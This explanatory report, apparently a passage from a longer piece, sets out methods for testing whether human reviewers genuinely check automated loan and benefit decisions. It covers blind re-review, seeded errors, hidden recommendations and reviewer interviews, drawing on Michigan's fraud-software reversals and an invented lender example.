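If 10% of recommendations are wrong, a sample of 100 files gives a range of about 4% to 16% at the usual 95% confidence level. With 400 files the range narrows to about 7% to 13%, and halving the margin again would take 1,600. The number of files sampled matters much more than their share of the total. In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises the EU's own institutions, gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate for decision logs. At that rate, an office that makes 200 decisions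 a year would check only 20, too few to estimate an error rate.

A long-running American programme shows what careful re-review costs. Every week, state agencies re-investigate random samples of refused unemployment claims, covering at least 150 a year for each of three grounds of refusal. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Supporting Statement A* (2024) estimates that each refused claim takes about 6.5 to 6.9 staff hours, at $58.13 an hour. At that rate, re-reviewing 400 files would cost roughly $156,000, or $390 each. Re-reviewing a loan file should cost much less, because the unemployment investigators also try to contact claimants and employers. If two people each spent half an hour on every loan file, 400 files would take 400 staff hours.

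Cheaper checks can miss errors. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Supporting Statement B* describes a 1991 pilot in four states where investigators checked paid claims by telephone instead of in person. The telephone checks cost about half as much, but in three of the states the estimated rate of overpayment was only 60% of the in-person figure. Re-reviewers who reread only the bank's file could miss a mistake that one call to the applicant would reveal.

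*Workers Denied*, a brief from the workers' rights organisation NELP, reports that the American programme found 9% to 19% of refusals of unemployment benefits improper over ten years. The re-review is not blind, because its forms record the facts before and after the investigation. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* also shows that in 2024 investigators did not interview the claimant in 41% to 56% of cases, depending on the ground of refusal.

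Re-reviewers make mistakes too. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which tests AI in public services, acknowledges that the human answers it uses as the standard are judgements and may be wrong. The bank should therefore report how often its two re-reviewers disagreed. If they disagreed on 8% of files, a 10% error rate probably includes many cases on which reasonable people differ.

### What Michigan found when it looked again

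Michigan's unemployment agency carried out one of the largest re-reviews of this kind, though probably not a blind one. Between October 2013 and August 2015, it used software to identify benefit fraud and assess penalties, and it later re-examined the fraud findings that people had not appealed. The counts and percentages for the two groups below come from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), and the rest is derived from them.

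| Who made the original finding | Findings re-examined | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Both groups | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

The final error rate for the software alone is 85%. The 93% that people often quote, as the Associated Press (2017) did, comes from an earlier batch. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the count for that batch as 20,965 of 22,427 cases.

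The boundary between the groups is also less certain than the table suggests. In May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) put roughly 28,000 cases in the group with staff involvement. Three months later, that group had fallen to 22,589 and the software-only group had grown. The agency may have reclassified some cases.

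The lower reversal rate suggests that investigators prevented some false accusations, but the agency did not assign cases to them at random. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), cases in the second group involved contact with the claimant as well as with staff. Claimants who replied may have had stronger or weaker cases from the start.

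The table includes only the people the investigators penalised, so measuring what the investigators achieved would also require knowing how many people they cleared. Suppose 85% of the accusations they received were false, as in the other group, and they never cleared anyone who was guilty. They would have had to clear nearly 62,000 cases to bring the false share down to 44%. If they cleared far fewer, most of the gap must have another cause.

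Even with an investigator involved, 44% of the findings were reversed. In most of those cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. An investigator could have checked the sums carefully and still failed to ask about intent, so a test of human review has to cover the question the reviewer was supposed to decide.

Michigan also provides evidence on decisions that nobody appeals, which reversal rates leave out. The agency reversed 70% of these unappealed fraud findings, while judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency's decisions of all kinds that reached them in the year to September 2016. The two sets of cases differ too much for a precise comparison, but people's failure to appeal clearly didn't show that the agency had been right.

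### Planting errors in the queue

Airport security already uses seeded test cases. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes Threat Image Projection, which adds fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable moments and then shows the screener whether she found them. The EDPS's checklist recommends testing people who supervise automated decisions in a similar way and recording their accuracy and speed, as long as the tests do not harm anyone or impair the operators' work.

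A bank could build its test from closed files in which the right answer is clear. It would change the names, attach a wrong recommendation, put the files in the ordinary queue and block any result from reaching a customer or credit agency. The errors should resemble those found in the blind re-review, from a wrong income figure on the first page to a contradiction between two bank statements. The bank also needs similar files with correct recommendations, because a reviewer who rejected every recommendation would catch every planted error.

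Careful testers with plenty of time should then review the same files. If they miss half the errors, it's unfair to expect ordinary reviewers to catch them all. Letting reviewers flag doubts also helps. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, divides error detection into two steps, identifying a problem and then deciding whether to override the system. A reviewer who flags an error but still approves the recommendation may be under pressure from her manager, and more training in spotting errors won't help with that.

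If reviewers catch 20% of 60 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 32%. With 200 errors, it would run from about 15% to 26%. Sixty errors are too few to judge individuals, because five reviewers would get only 12 each, and someone who catches 20% on average has a 7% chance of missing all 12. Preparing 60 files at half an hour each takes 30 hours, plus the technical work of inserting them safely.

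Reviewers who suspect a test pay more attention, so the result may overstate how well they usually review decisions. It also doesn't measure how well they did two years ago, when they may have had twice the caseload. A claimant can't run the test herself and has to ask a regulator or court to obtain one. Published experiments are a poor substitute. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, notes that most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks and indirect measures. Testing the bank's own staff in their normal queue avoids much of that problem.

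### Hiding the recommendation

If reviewers record a decision before they see the software's recommendation, the bank can see when they change their minds. To tell whether a change was an improvement, it also needs the correct answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes reviewers who over-rely on the software, by dropping a right decision for wrong advice, from those who use it well, by dropping a wrong decision for correct advice. If a reviewer's first decision matches the advice, nobody can tell whether she relied on it.

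Comparing two random groups of files gives a clearer measure of the software's influence. Suppose the bank takes 400 files that the software recommends refusing, hides the recommendation in a random 200 and shows it in the rest. If reviewers refuse 85% of the first group and 97% of the second, seeing the recommendation raised the refusal rate by 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 18. The bank would still need a re-review to find out whether the extra refusals were right.

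*AI Knows Best?* (2025) used this design to measure the effect of bad advice on tutoring decisions. On questions the AI got wrong, people who received its suggestions made more mistakes than a control group without them. Adding written reasoning to the suggestions made the problem worse. Explanations on a bank's review screen could therefore make a wrong recommendation more persuasive.

An experiment by the European Commission's research centre, which the EDPS describes, also gave recommendations to only some of its 1,400 participants, all professionals in hiring and lending. It compared software designed to reduce bias with software that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests before fairness. A bank's reviewers might therefore spot a wrong refusal and let it stand because refusing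 suits the bank.

Hiding recommendations adds little to the bank's costs, since reviewers are deciding these files anyway, although each file takes longer. But a reviewer who has to form her own view will probably read more closely than she did before the test, so a good result is weak evidence about earlier decisions.

### Asking reviewers to explain past decisions

Interviews take the least time of these tests. Asking five reviewers about ten files each, at 15 minutes a file, takes 12.5 hours. An investigator should choose the files at random and include many in which the reviewer agreed with the software.

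The interview can start at the reviewer's screen, where she shows how she would override a recommendation. The investigator then gives her a file she has already reviewed, without her notes or the outcome, and asks what she would check and what she would decide. After she answers, he shows her the original decision and asks why she made it and what would have changed it. If she says she always opens the bank statements, he can check that against the log.

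The main weakness is the reviewer's memory. The U.S. Department of Labor finds that reviews of its investigators' cases are more accurate when done soon after the cases finish, partly because staff remember them better. After six months, hardly anyone will remember one loan file among thousands. A reviewer who says "I don't remember" may be telling the truth, and one who explains the decision fluently may have just worked out the explanation from the file. Langer and colleagues warn of a similar problem in audits, where an organisation can justify almost any oversight arrangement in hindsight.

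The investigator can test the reviewer's explanations of her own decisions by also asking her, openly, to explain some of her colleagues' lending decisions. If she explains those just as convincingly, she understands lending, but her account of her own decisions doesn't show that she reviewed them.

### An invented lender

In this invented example, a lender's software recommends 12,000 refusals a month, and five reviewers check them. Each reviewer works 20 seven-hour days a month, so together they have 700 hours, or 3.5 minutes per file. The logs show an average of 40 seconds per file, so the reviewers spent only about 133 of those paid hours on the files. They overrode 72 recommendations, or 0.6%.

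An investigator then commissions two tests. A blind re-review of 400 randomly chosen recommendations finds 40 wrong (10%), with a confidence interval of about 7% to 13%. In a seeded test, the reviewers catch 12 of 60 planted errors (20%), with a confidence interval of about 12% to 32%.

If 10% of the 12,000 recommendations were wrong, there were about 1,200 errors. Even if all 72 overrides were correct, the reviewers caught at most 6% of those errors and left at least 1,128 people wrongly refused that month.

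#### Why 6% and 20% can both be right

Sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference between the two results. The highest possible catch rate, based on the re-review interval, is between about 5% and 9%, which is below the seeded interval's lower bound of 12%.

The planted errors may have been easier to spot than real ones, or the reviewers may have guessed that someone was testing them. The test may also have counted an error as caught when a reviewer flagged it, whereas the 6% includes only recommendations she changed.

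Alternatively, the re-reviewers may have been too quick to call recommendations wrong. If the true error rate were 3%, there would be 360 errors a month, and 72 correct overrides would be 20% of them. The rate would be that low only if 28 of the 40 supposed errors were reasonable refusals. A separate panel could check all 40 in a few days, without knowing which side had called them wrong. It should also check the 72 overrides, since any mistaken ones would lower the 6%.

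#### The lender's side

| Finding | Best innocent explanation | What would support it | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 minutes available per file | The files are simple | Careful testers finish sound reviews in less time | Careful testers need six minutes |
| 40 seconds spent on average | Reviewers did much of the work outside the system | Phone records or other logs that match the files | No trace of other work on these files |
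| 0.6% overridden | The software is accurate | A re-review that finds few errors | The 10% error rate, if the panel confirms it |
| 40 of 400 wrong | The re-reviewers were too lenient | The panel finds most of the refusals reasonable | The errors are plain facts, such as a wrong income |
| 12 of 60 planted errors caught | The errors were too hard to spot | Careful testers miss most of them too | Careful testers find nearly all |

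Each explanation is plausible on its own, but some of them weaken others. If the files are simple enough to review in 40 seconds, the lender will find it harder to argue that the errors in them were too subtle to find. The lender also can't rely on its software's accuracy unless it can discredit the re-review.

The lender may say that its reviewers glanced at the obvious refusals and read the doubtful ones properly. This fits the times, since they could have spent five minutes on each of 1,200 files, or 100 hours, and had 33 hours left for the other 10,800. But that is 11 seconds per file, so the lender would be admitting that its reviewers did no more than glance at 90% of the files.

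The investigator also has to avoid counting the short review times and the low override rate as two independent pieces of evidence, because a reviewer who clicks through her queue without examining the cases produces both. The tests deserve more weight because they measure whether she catches errors. The 567 unused hours help the lender on one point, since they suggest that its reviewers had more time than they used, but they also raise the question of what the reviewers were doing in that time.

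#### What it means for one applicant

All these figures describe the whole office, but an applicant has to prove what happened to her own file. The seeded test gives a rough estimate of the share of files that got a proper review. Suppose careful testers catch 54 of the 60 planted errors, or 90%. If reviewers who read a file properly do as well as the testers, and those who click through catch nothing, about 22% of files got a proper review (20% divided by 90%). Even at the top of the interval, the share is only about 36%.

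On those figures, the applicant's file probably got no genuine review. She could win even if she bears the legal burden, provided the court accepts evidence about the office as evidence about her case. A log showing that her own file was open for 15 seconds would strengthen her claim considerably.

Now suppose the careful testers catch only 24 of the 60, or 40%. The same calculation suggests that half the files got a proper review. Without other evidence, the court can't tell which half her file was in, and whoever bears the legal burden loses. A regulator that wants to fine the lender would also find its case much harder to prove on these figures, because the lender gets the benefit of the doubt.

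The lender may lose before the court reaches any of these calculations. If the lender bears the burden of substantiation and can't say who reviewed the file and what she considered, the court can accept the applicant's account. But the lender could win this case, even if most of its other reviews weren't genuine, if the reviewer made a note at the time about a rent increase that appears only in the applicant's bank statements.

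Better reviewing might not be enough to fix the lender's process. Perfect reviewers would have to correct 1,200 recommendations a month, and the EDPS says that an organisation should not put a system into use if it needs frequent human intervention to work correctly.

### Two checklists

An organisation that must be able to prove its reviews should have:

- **a log of what the reviewer opened and when she decided**, for every case, which proves that someone looked at the file before the decision took effect;
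- **system permissions and examples of completed overrides**, which prove that reviewers could change the result;
- **a maximum caseload based on timed reviews**, which proves that they had enough time;
- **specific reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing**, which help to prove that the reviewer used her judgement in that case;
- **a blind re-review of about 400 files, split by outcome**, which proves how often the software is wrong and how many errors remain after review;
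- **seeded tests, with careful testers' results for comparison**, which prove how many errors reviewers notice;
- **new tests after each major change to the software, screen or instructions**, which prove that the results apply to the period in dispute.

An investigator should obtain or do the following:

- **Get the log for the disputed file**, to establish whether anyone opened it, for how long, and what they read.
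- **Check one stated reason against the documents**, to establish whether the reviewer could have got it from the file and not just from the recommendation.
- **Watch a reviewer override a recommendation on the live system**, to establish whether she has the power and knows how to use it.
- **Count overrides by reviewer and direction**, to establish whether staff ever changed results in favour of people like the claimant.
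- **Re-review a random sample and all the overrides**, to establish the largest share of errors that reviewers could have caught.
- **Ask for a seeded test, or the results of earlier ones**, to establish whether reviewers notice errors when the right answer is known.
- **Match every figure to the date of the decision**, to establish that it describes the same software, instructions and caseload.
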